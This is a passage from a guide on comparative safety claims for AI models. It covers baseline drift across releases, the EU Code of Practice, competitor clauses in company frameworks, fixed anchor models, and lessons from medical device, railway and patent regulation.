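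A developer can avoid some of these problems by rehearsing the analysis on existing models. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers first tried their analysis on 14 existing models. They registered the final version on 25 March 2026 and then ran it on six models released later. They counted only the first of these, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test and labelled the other five exploratory. The developer of N could similarly rehearse on O and its predecessors, correct the faults it finds, and register the plan before N finishes training.

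## Keeping the baseline from slipping over successive models

N will have successors, and a small worsening that the developer accepts at each release can add up. Suppose it accepts any new model whose rate of harmful answers is at most 10% higher than the previous model's, and every model uses the whole allowance. If r₀ is N's rate, the rate after k releases is

r_k = r₀ × 1.1ᵏ.

| Model | Harmful answers | Compared with the previous model | Compared with N |
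|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2.00% | – | – |
| First successor | 2.20% | 10% worse | 10% worse |
| Second successor | 2.42% | 10% worse | 21% worse |
| Third successor | 2.66% | 10% worse | 33% worse |
| Fourth successor | 2.93% | 10% worse | 46% worse |
| Fifth successor | 3.22% | 10% worse | 61% worse |

The fifth successor passed its comparison, as did the four models before it, and it is still 61% worse than N.

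A margin in percentage points has the same problem. The developer of N allowed itself half a point in each category. If it allows the same margin for every release, a rate of 2% can rise to 4.5% after five releases, which is worse than the 4% rate of O, the model that N was meant to improve on.

Not every model will use the full allowance for being less safe than its predecessor, and some will be safer. But a developer that picks the most capable candidate from those that pass may often pick one near the limit, because stricter safeguards tend to reduce helpfulness somewhat. Drug researchers worry about the same problem in chains of non-inferiority trials and call it biocreep.

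### Safe reference models in the EU Code of Practice

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, includes a procedure for comparing a new model with an accepted one. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

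That chapter covers the "systemic" risks of the most advanced models, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers make the comparison separately for each risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set three conditions for a "safe reference model":

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with a finding that the risk is acceptable and a report to the EU's AI Office.
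- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. It also assumes it for any other model if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

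- After identifying the risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. (A higher score here means more dangerous ability.) The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- There is no known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

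The developer also has to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for what it doesn't know about the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference that the new model matches. Otherwise, it has to treat the new model like any other and complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

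The label mainly exempts the developer from outside scrutiny. For the risk in question, the developer doesn't have to get an independent external evaluation or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer doesn't have to update that report every six months either. It still has to run its own tests, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why both models meet their conditions.

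This last duty is an important protection against slippage. Under the Code, a developer has to judge the new model's risk against criteria it set in advance, so it can't justify a release merely by showing that the new model resembles the old one.

The baseline could still slip, partly because the Code sets no number for a "minor" gain and no limit on the sum of such gains. If a developer disregards a two-point gain on a test of dangerous biology at each of five releases, a score that started at 40% reaches 50%. This can happen only if each model becomes the reference for the next, and it isn't clear whether the Code permits that. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped the external evaluation arguably hasn't. The AI Office could close this gap by stating that such a model can't serve as a reference.

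The benchmarks may also stop distinguishing between models. If the reference scores 98%, a much more capable successor can score 98% as well. The third condition covers only *known* differences, so a developer that investigates less can meet it more easily. Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without the full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think them unsafe. Because the developer needn't publish a summary for a "similarly safe" model, outsiders may not notice a chain of such models.

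### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

A baseline can also slip because of another company's model. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a clause could let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

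OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the other model exists and lacks comparable safeguards, and judge that its own change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

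The companies' main argument is that strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can use another model. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its contribution to the risk would then be small, and Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant companies adopt them. Williams and colleagues suspect that cost is another reason, though none of the frameworks mentions it.

They find the argument intuitively reasonable, but point out that a company would have to verify three things before relying on it:

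1. The competitor's model has really crossed the threshold of dangerous capability.
2. Its safeguards are really weaker.
3. Weakening one's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

It is hard for a company to measure dangerous capabilities even in its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it was still working out whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only the published scores to go on, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. A competitor's safeguards are also hard to assess, because companies keep some of them confidential and testing a model from outside doesn't reveal them all.

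The third depends on the kind of harm. For a biological weapon, the total risk stays the same only if terrorists know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the argument is much weaker, since a second carelessly built product exposes more people. It is also much weaker for loss of control, since if two models each independently have a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

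Williams and colleagues also describe two ways standards could erode even if every company assessed its competitors perfectly. In a "race to the bottom", one reckless company triggers a rapid weakening of standards across the industry. In the "boiling frog" scenario, each company accepts a small increase in risk that looks harmless by itself, without anyone adding up the increases.

OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its competitor helps with the first problem. If two companies both keep that promise and know each other's safeguards, neither can use the other as an excuse to keep loosening its own. But this protection depends on accurate estimates. Suppose company A blocks 98% of attacks and company B blocks 96%. A wrongly believes B blocks only 90%, and lowers its own rate to 92%. B correctly estimates A's new rate and lowers its own to 93%. Both safeguards are now weaker, though each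 company believed it was following the rule. A third company that ignores safety could also lead both to weaken their safeguards.

Developers may also face legal liability. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each owner can truthfully say that precautions at its own mine wouldn't have saved him, but courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

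The Code's rule on reference models is stricter than these clauses in one important respect. A developer may use a competitor's model as a reference only if it has nearly complete information about it and no reason to think its risk unacceptable. Under a competitor clause, the other model matters precisely because it may be unsafe. (The Code does make an exception for security. A developer needn't protect a model against theft under the Code if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download.)

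### How the clauses have changed

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (3.4, 2026) says that if one developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

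In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised strict safeguards but reserved the right to lower them if a competitor didn't match them. In the new version, it promises to follow its own plan and commits to the stricter industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much this changes. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the rewrite and notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter on the post calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". For baselines, the commenter has the stronger argument, because a company that can revise its promise still breaks it by doing worse while the promise is in force, whereas under a conditional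 promise it can do worse without breach whenever the condition isn't met.

The new policy also contains some fixed reference points, which are more useful here than its promises about competitors. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its first filters of this kind. That standard stays the same when competitors change theirs or Anthropic replaces its own filters. To check that it is being met, though, the company has to keep the original filters running and attack them with current methods.

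The policy's threshold for automated AI research is partly fixed too. To judge whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace it observed before AI contributed much to the research. If it compared each year only with the one before, the pace could rise by 20% a year and more than double in four years (1.2⁴ = 2.07) without doubling in any single year.

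A developer can also loosen the rules for testing. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It reasonably argued that rushed testers are worse at bringing out a model's full abilities, but a model can change a lot in three extra months. Anthropic at least publishes each version of its rules with a list of changes, so readers can judge all the changes together and not just the latest one.

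OpenAI's position is less clear. In May 2026, it still called its *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the competitor clause, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic made four updates between February and July 2026), so a developer that cites such a clause in its baseline record should give the version and date.

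### Medical devices and railways

Regulators outside AI have decades of experience with products that companies justify by comparison with earlier ones. In the United States, most medical devices that need the FDA's clearance get it through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and usually doesn't have to prove safety from scratch. The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so chains of comparisons can stretch back to products sold before the law took effect in 1976. Those products never had to pass a modern review, much like the AI models from before July 2025 that the EU's Code accepts as references.

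A manufacturer can sometimes use a predicate device that has had a serious recall. The recall is a good reason to check the new device for the same fault, though it doesn't prove that the fault is there. Similarly, an AI developer should know which later models relied on a given reference, so that it can check all of them if the reference turns out to be unsafe.

EU railway law is stricter about the reference. A company that changes part of a railway can show that it has controlled a hazard in one of three ways. It can follow a code of practice, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Code of practice* defines as written rules for controlling specific hazards. It can estimate the risk directly, or it can compare the new system with a similar reference system. Under Regulation 402/2013, a reference system has to meet these conditions:

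- Experience in use has shown that its level of safety is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval today in the country where the company is making the change.
- Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
- It operates under similar conditions.
- Its environment is similar.

If the new system differs from the reference, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe, using another reference or one of the other two methods.

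The words "would still qualify" matter most. An old signalling system may have been legal when it was built but no longer qualify as a reference, because standards have risen since. Under 510(k), by contrast, a device can remain a valid predicate long after engineers have learned to build better ones. Williams and colleagues mention a related principle in European transport, that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

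AI developers can't copy the railway rule exactly. Trains run for decades, but a model may be on the market for months before its successor arrives, so experience in use is weaker evidence. Attackers also change a model's environment much faster than weather and wear change a railway's. But a developer can easily ask whether it would release the old model under its current criteria. If not, being "no worse" than that model is a poor reason to release a new one.

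### Testing against a fixed anchor

To keep the baseline from slipping, a developer can choose one model as a fixed anchor and test every new model against both its immediate predecessor and the anchor. The first comparison shows what will change for current users, and the second shows how much has changed in total since the anchor.

The anchor should be a model whose risk the developer has already justified in absolute terms, not just the oldest one that still runs. N is a better choice than O here because, with O as the anchor, all of N's improvement could disappear before anyone noticed a problem. The developer then has to keep its working copy of N for as long as N is the anchor, even after testing the next model.

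Next, the developer sets a cumulative limit. It might decide that no successor's rate of harmful answers may exceed N's by more than half a percentage point, however many releases come between them. If N's rate is 2%, the limit is 2.5%, and the third successor in the table at the start of this section exceeds it. The developer should set a cumulative limit for each category of harm, with a smaller one for weapons, and keep its fixed limits as well.

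Comparing each new model directly with the anchor takes far fewer requests than dividing the half point among five releases and allowing each model to be 0.1 points worse than the last. The number of requests a test needs grows with the inverse square of the margin. On the earlier assumptions, if the two models are equally safe, ruling out a worsening of half a point takes about 11,000 requests. Ruling out 0.1 points takes 25 times as many, or about 274,000, at every release. The direct comparison also doesn't require developers to guess how many releases there will be.

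The developer should also write down in advance when it may replace the anchor. Good reasons include:

- A later model is clearly safer, in which case the ceiling should fall with it.
- N can no longer run, or the product has changed so much that the comparison has lost its meaning.
- New evidence shows that N's own risk is unacceptable.

N's age isn't a good reason to retire it, and neither is a new model's failure in the comparison. Before retiring N, the developer should run it side by side with the new anchor on fresh requests and carry over the part of the limit already used. If the new anchor is 0.3 points worse than N, its successors have 0.2 points left. Resetting the limit to half a point would let the baseline slip again. The side-by-side test also guards against luck, since a model picked for an unusually good score will probably do a little worse next time.

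If N can no longer serve as a baseline because it is unsafe, the developer has to re-examine every model whose release it justified by comparison with N. The Code allows six months for this, which seems long for a company that may release several models in that time. During the review, a developer that hosts its own models can add a filter or restrict access within days.

New attacks are a reason to test the anchor and the latest model again, even if neither has changed. Suppose that somebody finds a new way past the safeguards, and the developer gets these results:

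| Attacks used in the test | N (anchor) | Latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Old and new attacks | 12.0% | 12.3% |

If the developer retested only the latest model, it would compare 12.3% with N's old 2.0% and wrongly conclude that safety had fallen sharply since N. The second row shows that the latest model is only 0.3 points worse than N under the same attacks, which is within the limit. But both models are now far more dangerous than the developer believed when it accepted N. The latest model passes the comparison, but N should no longer be the anchor, and the developer has to fix the weakness before it can call either model acceptably safe.

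An anchor works less well for harms that depend on new abilities. If N can't carry out a long cyberattack, its rate is zero, and any successor that can will look worse, however good its safeguards are. The developer should still keep the anchor, report the new danger as an increase since N, and justify that increase separately with a full risk assessment. The same applies if the developer weakens a safeguard because a competitor has done so. Its reason may be defensible, but the model is still less safe than N, and the record should show by how much.

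## What patent examination can and cannot teach about safety claims

Regulators of medical devices and railways compare new products with older ones to judge whether they are safe. Patent examiners make a similar comparison to decide whether an inventor deserves a patent, a temporary right to stop others from making, using or selling the invention. The United States passed its first patent law in 1790, so lawyers have had a long time to argue about what makes such a comparison fair. A developer can borrow several of patent law's rules for its baseline record. Others don't suit safety claims, because they test for inventiveness, and an inventive safeguard can be useless. The mapping from patent rules to safety claims is this reference's own.

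### Prior art and novelty

US patent law requires an invention to be new and not obvious, and the application to describe it clearly enough for someone in the field to make and use it (Perritt, 2026, *Flash of Inspiration*).

To judge the first two, examiners compare the invention with the prior art, meaning everything made public before the inventor filed the application. Oppenheimer, in *The Artificial Intelligence Solution to the Patent Obviousness Problem*, quotes the US statute, which covers earlier patents, printed publications, products on sale or in public use, and anything else available to the public. An inventor's own article can also count, though US law gives the inventor a year after publication to file. Ni (2026), in *The Struggling Hypothetical*, notes that confidential internal documents don't count.

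Suppose the developer applies for a patent on N's new filter. The filter (a) reads each reply before the user sees it, (b) blocks harmful replies and (c) passes doubtful ones to a second model. The examiner finds an article by Smith that describes (a) and (b), and another by Jones that describes (c). To reject the filter for lack of novelty, the examiner needs one earlier disclosure that contains every element. Neither article contains all three, so the filter is new in the legal sense even though all its parts are old. Emch (2023), a supervisory examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), uses the same two names to explain the rule in *Declaration practice under 37 CFR 1.132 (Rule 132)*.

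Oppenheimer considers novelty relatively easy to judge. Obviousness causes more trouble. It was the most common reason for rejecting claims in US patent applications in the year to February 2024, accounting for 39% of rejections. Inadequate description of how to make and use the invention came second, at 24%.

### Obviousness and inventive step

A US examiner has to decide whether the filter as a whole would have been obvious, before the filing date, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) list three questions from a 1966 Supreme Court case, *Graham v. John Deere*:

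- What does the prior art contain?
- How does the invention differ from it?
- How much skill does an ordinary practitioner have?

The prior art for the filter includes Smith's and Jones's articles, and the filter differs from Smith's in having a second model. The ordinary practitioner might be an engineer with a few years' experience building filters. If that engineer knew how to add a second model and would have expected it to catch more harmful replies, the filter is probably obvious. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that combining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious when the results are predictable. The examiner also considers any evidence that the invention sold well, met a long-felt need, succeeded where others had failed or produced unexpected results.

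The USPTO treats an expected benefit as the strongest reason to think that someone would have combined two earlier ideas. So the more confident engineers are that a safeguard will work, the harder it is to patent, even though a safety team would want that safeguard.

The European Patent Office (EPO) calls its requirement "inventive step". The EPO's *Problem-solution approach* has three stages:

1. Find the closest prior art.
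2. Establish the technical problem to be solved.
3. Consider whether the skilled person, starting from that prior art and that problem, would have found the invention obvious.

According to the EPO's *Determination of the closest prior art*, the closest prior art is a single disclosure, usually with a similar use, that needs the fewest changes to arrive at the invention. Here that would be Smith's filter. To define the problem, the examiner identifies how the invention differs from the closest prior art and what technical effect the difference has. If the second model lets fewer harmful replies through, the problem is how to achieve that reduction. The examiner then asks whether the skilled person would have found the answer in Jones's article.

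The EPO appeal boards' *Inventive step* describes the same approach with an extra stage, in which the examiner assesses the invention's results against the closest prior art. If tests show that the second model makes no difference, the filter hasn't solved the problem. The EPO's *Formulation of the objective technical problem* then requires the examiner to reformulate the problem.

(The details of patent law also change. Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines what's new for novelty and prior art* describes a new approach to judging the novelty of "selection inventions", which pick out part of something already known more generally. It was due to take effect on 1 April 2026.)

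### The skilled person

The skilled person is an imaginary figure whom examiners presume to know all the relevant prior art, which no real engineer does, but to have only ordinary skill and creativity. Ni cites a court decision that distinguishes the skilled person from the inventor, judges, laypeople, and "geniuses in the art". US courts have sometimes imagined a team instead, such as a neurologist working with a pharmacologist. Examiners can consider several factors when deciding how skilled the person is, including the problems and known solutions in the field, how fast it moves, how sophisticated its technology is, and how educated its workers are.

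The same imaginary person sets the standard for the description in the application. US law requires a disclosure that would enable a skilled person to make and use the invention. Emch adds that this should not require undue experimentation.

Lawyers now disagree about whether the skilled person has AI tools. In *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), a US appeals court endorsed, on Ni's reading, a skilled person with access to machine learning. Ni sorts the proposed responses into keeping the present standard, adapting it and replacing it. One adaptation would give the skilled person the best available model in the field. Perritt asks whether a skilled person with generative AI would find every invention obvious, in which case nobody could get a patent. He thinks inventions that come from a sudden insight would still be patentable, because AI can imitate methodical experiments but can't have such insights.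 His argument depends on a limit of AI that may not last and may never have existed. Oppenheimer would use AI to help examiners judge obviousness more predictably and with less hindsight.

A developer faces a similar question when it describes the attackers N should withstand. A fraudster with a good coding assistant can try many more things than one without, so a claim about "ordinary attackers" goes out of date as their tools improve. The developer should at least write down which AI tools it assumes attackers have.

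### Proving that an invention is better

The rules on comparative tests are the most useful part of patent law for a developer. Inventors often claim that their product works better than an earlier one, and patent offices have had to decide what evidence to accept.

The EPO's *Sufficient evidence for alleged advantages* describes the boards' case law, under which an examiner ignores an alleged advantage if the applicant gives too little evidence to support the comparison with the closest prior art. Writing the advantage into the application doesn't count as evidence. The boards are also wary of absolute terms. In one case, a company described the copolymers (a type of plastic) made by its method as "high quality". The board wanted to know whether their quality was higher than, similar to or lower than that of copolymers made by the earlier method. Similarly, calling a model "safe" doesn't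 show whether it is safer than an earlier model.

Applicants can't compare their invention with whatever is convenient. The EPO's *Comparative tests* describes a case in which an applicant compared its invention with commercial products that it had evidently picked at random. The board rejected the comparison because an advantage over those products didn't show an advantage over the closest prior art.

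An applicant also has to show that the advantage comes from the feature that distinguishes the invention. This may mean building a version of the older product that differs from the invention only in that feature, much as the developer tests N with and without its filter. That version has to represent the actual prior art well enough that the effect would occur there too. OpenAI's pair of models for testing safe completions raises this issue, because an effect seen in two small models may not carry over to a larger released one.

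Test conditions have to match too. Another board considered tests of marine coatings, in which researchers immerse painted panels in the sea and see what grows on them. Growth depends on the temperature, the sunlight and the local species, so the board would accept a comparison only if the panels had been in the same place at the same time of year. It would accept two separate test reports only if their conditions were reasonably comparable. Similarly, a developer can't rely on a comparison between O's launch score and N's new one unless both models were tested under comparable conditions.

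For cosmetics claimed to feel better, the boards want blind tests by people who had no part in making or patenting the invention. They also want enough detail for others to repeat a test. One patent owner withheld its test protocol for commercial reasons, and the board found the results neither verifiable nor plausible.

The USPTO's requirements are similar. Emch tells applicants to describe what they tested, the conditions, the results for both products and the analysis. Saying that the older invention "did not perform well" is not enough without the actual results. The difference must be both statistically and practically significant, and the tests must match the scope of the claim.

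*In re Clemens* (1980) shows how strict the last requirement can be. The applicants claimed a process at elevated temperatures, including some as low as 60°C. Their tests showed unexpected results at 110°C and 130°C, but earlier work had reported improved results at 60°C. The evidence therefore supported only a narrower claim in the same application, limited to temperatures above 100°C.

### What a developer can borrow

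Patent examiners judge obviousness as of the filing date because almost any invention looks obvious once someone has explained it. A developer can likewise set a reference date for its comparison, such as 1 September, and list the models on the market and the attacks known on that day. It then can't leave out a strong competitor as too recent or add a weak one released later.

A developer can search for the closest earlier system as a patent examiner would, by reading the claim first and then deciding what to look for and where. It can record which products it considered, but it doesn't need to test them all. A European Patent Office board has held that a patent owner facing attacks from several starting points doesn't need to run a comparative test for each, as long as the test it does run is representative.

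The EPO doesn't let an applicant answer a convincing objection based on one earlier document by arguing that another is closer. Likewise, if N does worse than O, the developer can't restore the claim by showing that N beats some other model.

**A table that matches each element to evidence.** To judge novelty, an examiner checks the earlier disclosure against every element of the claim. The developer can check its evidence in the same way. Suppose that 800 of the 2,000 harmful requests concern fraud, 600 weapons and 600 self-harm. Its claim about O and N might then break down like this, with 95% intervals:

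| Element of the claim | Evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app for adults, with the standard filters on for both models | Log of versions and settings for every reply | Yes |
| English-language requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm | The list of requests, by subject | Yes |
| N gives harmful answers at least half a point less often than O | 1.2 to 2.8 points less often | Yes |
| N is at most half a point worse on fraud | 2.4 to 5.4 points better | Yes |
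| N is at most half a point worse on weapons | 0.4 to 2.6 points better | Yes |
| N is at most half a point worse on self-harm | Between 1.5 points better and 1.5 points worse | No |
| N's rate is below 1% for weapons | One harmful reply in 600 | Yes |
| N refuses at most three points more harmless requests | Between 0.1 points fewer and 2.1 points more | Yes |

If an examiner finds only seven of an invention's eight elements in Smith's article, the article doesn't defeat the invention's novelty. Similarly, the developer needs evidence for all eight elements of its claim to support it. A reader could easily miss the gap in the evidence on self-harm if the paragraph is about N's excellent overall result.

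**A claim should be no wider than the tests behind it.** The developer tested only single requests in English, so it has no basis for a claim about long conversations or Spanish. It can also follow the structure of the application in *Clemens* by writing a narrower fallback claim before testing, such as one about fraud and weapons only. The results in the table would support the fallback claim but not the broad one.

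The developer should still disclose that the broad claim failed, because a reader who sees only the fallback wouldn't learn that N might be worse on self-harm. The developer should also keep the number of fallbacks small, because each one is another chance to succeed by luck.

Patent law's standard of ordinary skill is the right one for deciding how much detail to record. A competent evaluator with access to both models should be able to rerun the comparison from the record without guessing at the settings or asking the developer's staff. Because a model's replies vary from run to run, the second evaluator should expect similar rates, not identical replies.

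In return for such detail, an inventor gets exclusive rights until 20 years after filing. A developer that publishes how its safeguards work gets no comparable right, and attackers can read what it publishes. Applying the patent rule in full would require the developer to explain how to build the safeguard, but an evaluator mostly needs to know how to run the test.

### Where patent law misleads

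Patent law assumes a practitioner of ordinary skill, but a safeguard has to withstand unusually able people. Suppose 10,000 people try to get past N's filter and all but one fail. The filter is excellent by the standard of ordinary skill, but if the one who succeeds posts the method online, the other 9,999 may be able to use it the next day. The developer should still keep patent law's assumption that the skilled person knows everything already public. An attacker who has read every published method is a sensible minimum for a test, even though few real attackers have.

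The fixed date can also mislead. When an EPO examiner defines the problem, nobody may rely on knowledge acquired after the filing date. In one case, this rule excluded a fault in an older device that was discovered only later. If the developer tests N in September and somebody publishes a new attack in December, N's filter is still as inventive as it was in September. But the attack may put N's users in much more danger than the developer told them, so the developer shouldn't disregard it because it came later. The September result remains true as a dated statement. To keep saying that N "is" safer than O, the developer has to retest both models, just as it would retest an anchor.

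The Graham questions and the problem-solution approach also don't cover whether anything else got worse. A filter that blocked half of N's harmful answers and a third of its harmless ones could still be new and inventive. In medicine, a different authority handles this problem. Ni explains that companies usually apply for a patent on a new compound before preclinical research begins, and that the FDA oversees the safety tests that follow. A patent on a new drug is therefore not evidence that the drug is safe. According to an industry figure that Ni cites, only 12% of the candidates that enter clinical trials win US approval.

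Patent examiners may count commercial success in an invention's favour if the sales are due to the invention and not to advertising. For a model, higher sales can bring more harmful requests, which can cancel out the benefit of a lower rate of harmful responses.

A US applicant can also skip a comparison that a safety team would want. If the examiner rejects the filter as an obvious combination of Smith's and Jones's ideas, the applicant only has to test it against Smith's filter. Emch explains that a test against the combination would compare the invention with itself. That is fair to inventors, but a combination that nobody has built may be the safest option available. In the earlier invented example, O with the new filter gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests, and N with the same filter did so for 2%. O with the new filter wasn't prior art because nobody had sold it, but users would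 have been better off with it.

The burden of proof also differs. A US examiner has to make a case against a patent, supported by findings of fact, before the applicant has to answer. If safety claims worked like this, outsiders would have to show that N wasn't safer before the developer had to prove anything. They can't switch off N's filters, run an old version of O or read the developer's logs, so many weak claims would survive untested.

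The EPO's rule on alleged improvements suits safety claims much better. Under that rule, a party that relies on an advantage has to prove it. In a recent case, the board therefore rejected a patent owner's argument that its opponent should have to show that the claimed effects were absent. Once the owner has produced convincing evidence, the opponent needs only to raise substantiated doubts. (US practice is closer to this than it first appears, since an applicant who relies on unexpected results has to supply the evidence.) For N, the developer would have to prove the improvement, and a critic who found that the judge was more lenient with N's replies wouldn't also have to calculate the correct rates.

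The standard of proof is also too low for severe harms. Emch says that an examiner shouldn't reject a claim if it is "more likely than not" that the invention is patentable. An undeserved patent can be expensive for competitors, but releasing a dangerous model can be far worse. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, as in the earlier calculation for rare harms, the developer should release N only if the chance that it is unsafe is below about 1%, whereas the patent standard would allow release at 49%.

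### Four possible safeguards for N

A developer that announces a "new, patented safety filter" hasn't shown that the filter works, although the wording invites readers to assume it does. Suppose that O's rate of harmful answers is 4% and that N is O with a different filter, so any change in the rate is due to the filter or to chance.

| N's filter | N's rate | Patent on the filter? | Is N safer than O on this test? |
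|---|---|---|---|
| New and effective | 2% | Possible, if it wasn't obvious | Yes |
| New and ineffective | 4% | Possible, if it wasn't obvious | No |
| Copied and effective | 2% | No | Yes |
| Copied and ineffective | 4% | No | No |

If a filter is both new and effective, the developer may be able to claim both an invention and an improvement, but it needs separate evidence for each. The tests show that N's rate is lower. Only a comparison with the prior art can show that nobody had made such a filter before. The 2% also calls for some caution, because the filter is new and attackers haven't had time to study it.

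The filter could be patentable even if it stops no more harmful answers than the old one, as long as it works in a way that no engineer would have thought of. An EPO board has said that comparative tests aren't essential when the invention is already non-obvious without them. However, the owner couldn't cite greater effectiveness as a reason to grant the patent.

Suppose the developer uses a filter that a competitor described in full last year. Nobody can now patent that filter, however well it works, because it is no longer new and unexpected results don't change that. The combination of N and the filter may be new, since N is new, but the USPTO lists using a known technique to improve a similar product in the same way as a standard example of obviousness. This doesn't weaken the safety claim, because N still gives half as many harmful answers as O, and users would gain nothing if the developer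 had invented the filter.

Copying can be the more responsible choice. A published filter may have survived a year of attacks, while nobody outside the company has tested a secret new one. But copying can be the less responsible choice if attackers have spent that year learning to get around the published filter. The developer should therefore test N against both new attacks and those developed for the competitor's filter.

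A developer might install a well-known filter on N and cite the competitor's good results with it. But the filter may have been trained to recognise the competitor's harmful replies, and N's may be worded differently. In this example, N's rate of harmful replies stays at 4%, so the filter does not help N's users, despite its reputation. As with comparative tests at the EPO, an effect in one setting is useful evidence about another only if there is good reason to expect it there too.

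### When a patent depends on an improvement

A patent lawyer could reply that these cases overstate the contrast, because inventive step sometimes depends on whether the invention is demonstrably better. The EPO's boards accept an unexpected advantage in a comparative test as an indication of inventive step. They also accept that a significant improvement over the closest prior art can sometimes make an invention patentable even if it looks obvious at first.

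The improvement can be in safety. BlueIron IP, a patent consultancy, reproduces the USPTO's summary of *In re May* (1978), which concerned a method of relieving pain without causing physical dependence. An examiner had rejected the method as obvious, but evidence that the compound was non-addictive overcame the rejection because people had expected it to be addictive.

The reply is right that a well-run test of whether a painkiller is addictive is useful to both a patent examiner and a doctor, and the developer should adopt the rules for such tests. But the examiner uses the result to infer how inventive the compound was, which depends on what people expected. In one US case, an applicant's mixture worked better than the sum of its parts, but earlier work had taught people to expect that, so the result didn't count as unexpected. xepc.eu's *Enhanced effect*, which reproduces EPO case law,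 similarly states that an enhanced effect doesn't prove inventive step if it emerged from obvious tests.

In *In re Corkill* (1985), a mixture did only as well as one of its components alone, but the court accepted the result as unexpected because people would have predicted a worse one.

Judging models this way could reward the wrong result. Suppose engineers expect a new filter to cut the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 2%, and it does. The result is unsurprising, so it does little to show inventiveness, but it is the improvement the safety team wanted. Now suppose they expect a more capable model to give harmful answers to 8% of requests, and it gives them to only 4%. That result is surprising and may deserve a patent, but the model is no safer than O.

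If the developer holds a patent on N's filter, the patent application may contain good comparative tests. The developer should publish those tests with its safety claim, identify the version of the filter it tested, and leave the patent out of the argument.

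## Publishing the record and having it checked

A baseline record protects readers only if someone outside the developer's team can read and criticize it. The developer of N should show the record to a reviewer before testing, while a weak plan can still be fixed, and again afterwards, so the reviewer can check which claims the results support.

### The completed record for O and N

The dates, people and settings below are made up, like the rest of the example. For each field, the right-hand column gives an entry that a reviewer should reject. Most of these entries could be true, but they would let the developer decide later what they meant.

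| Field | Completed entry | Entry to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The full sentence about N (release 1.0) and O (final release), with its half-point minimum gain, its limits on each category, on weapons and on refusals, and its exclusions | "N is our safest model yet" |
| Fallback claim | The same sentence for fraud and weapons only | "We will report the areas where N improved" |
| Comparison system | O with the filters and system prompt that users have on 1 September. We also considered three competing apps and list their versions | "Our previous model" |
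| Requests | 2,000 harmful ones (800 fraud, 600 weapons, 600 self-harm) and 2,000 harmless ones, all written after we finished collecting N's training data | "A broad set of challenging prompts" |
| Sample size | Enough for the overall claim if N is 2 points better. Too few for self-harm if N is only as safe as O, which would take about 11,000 | "2,000 requests, which is a large sample" |
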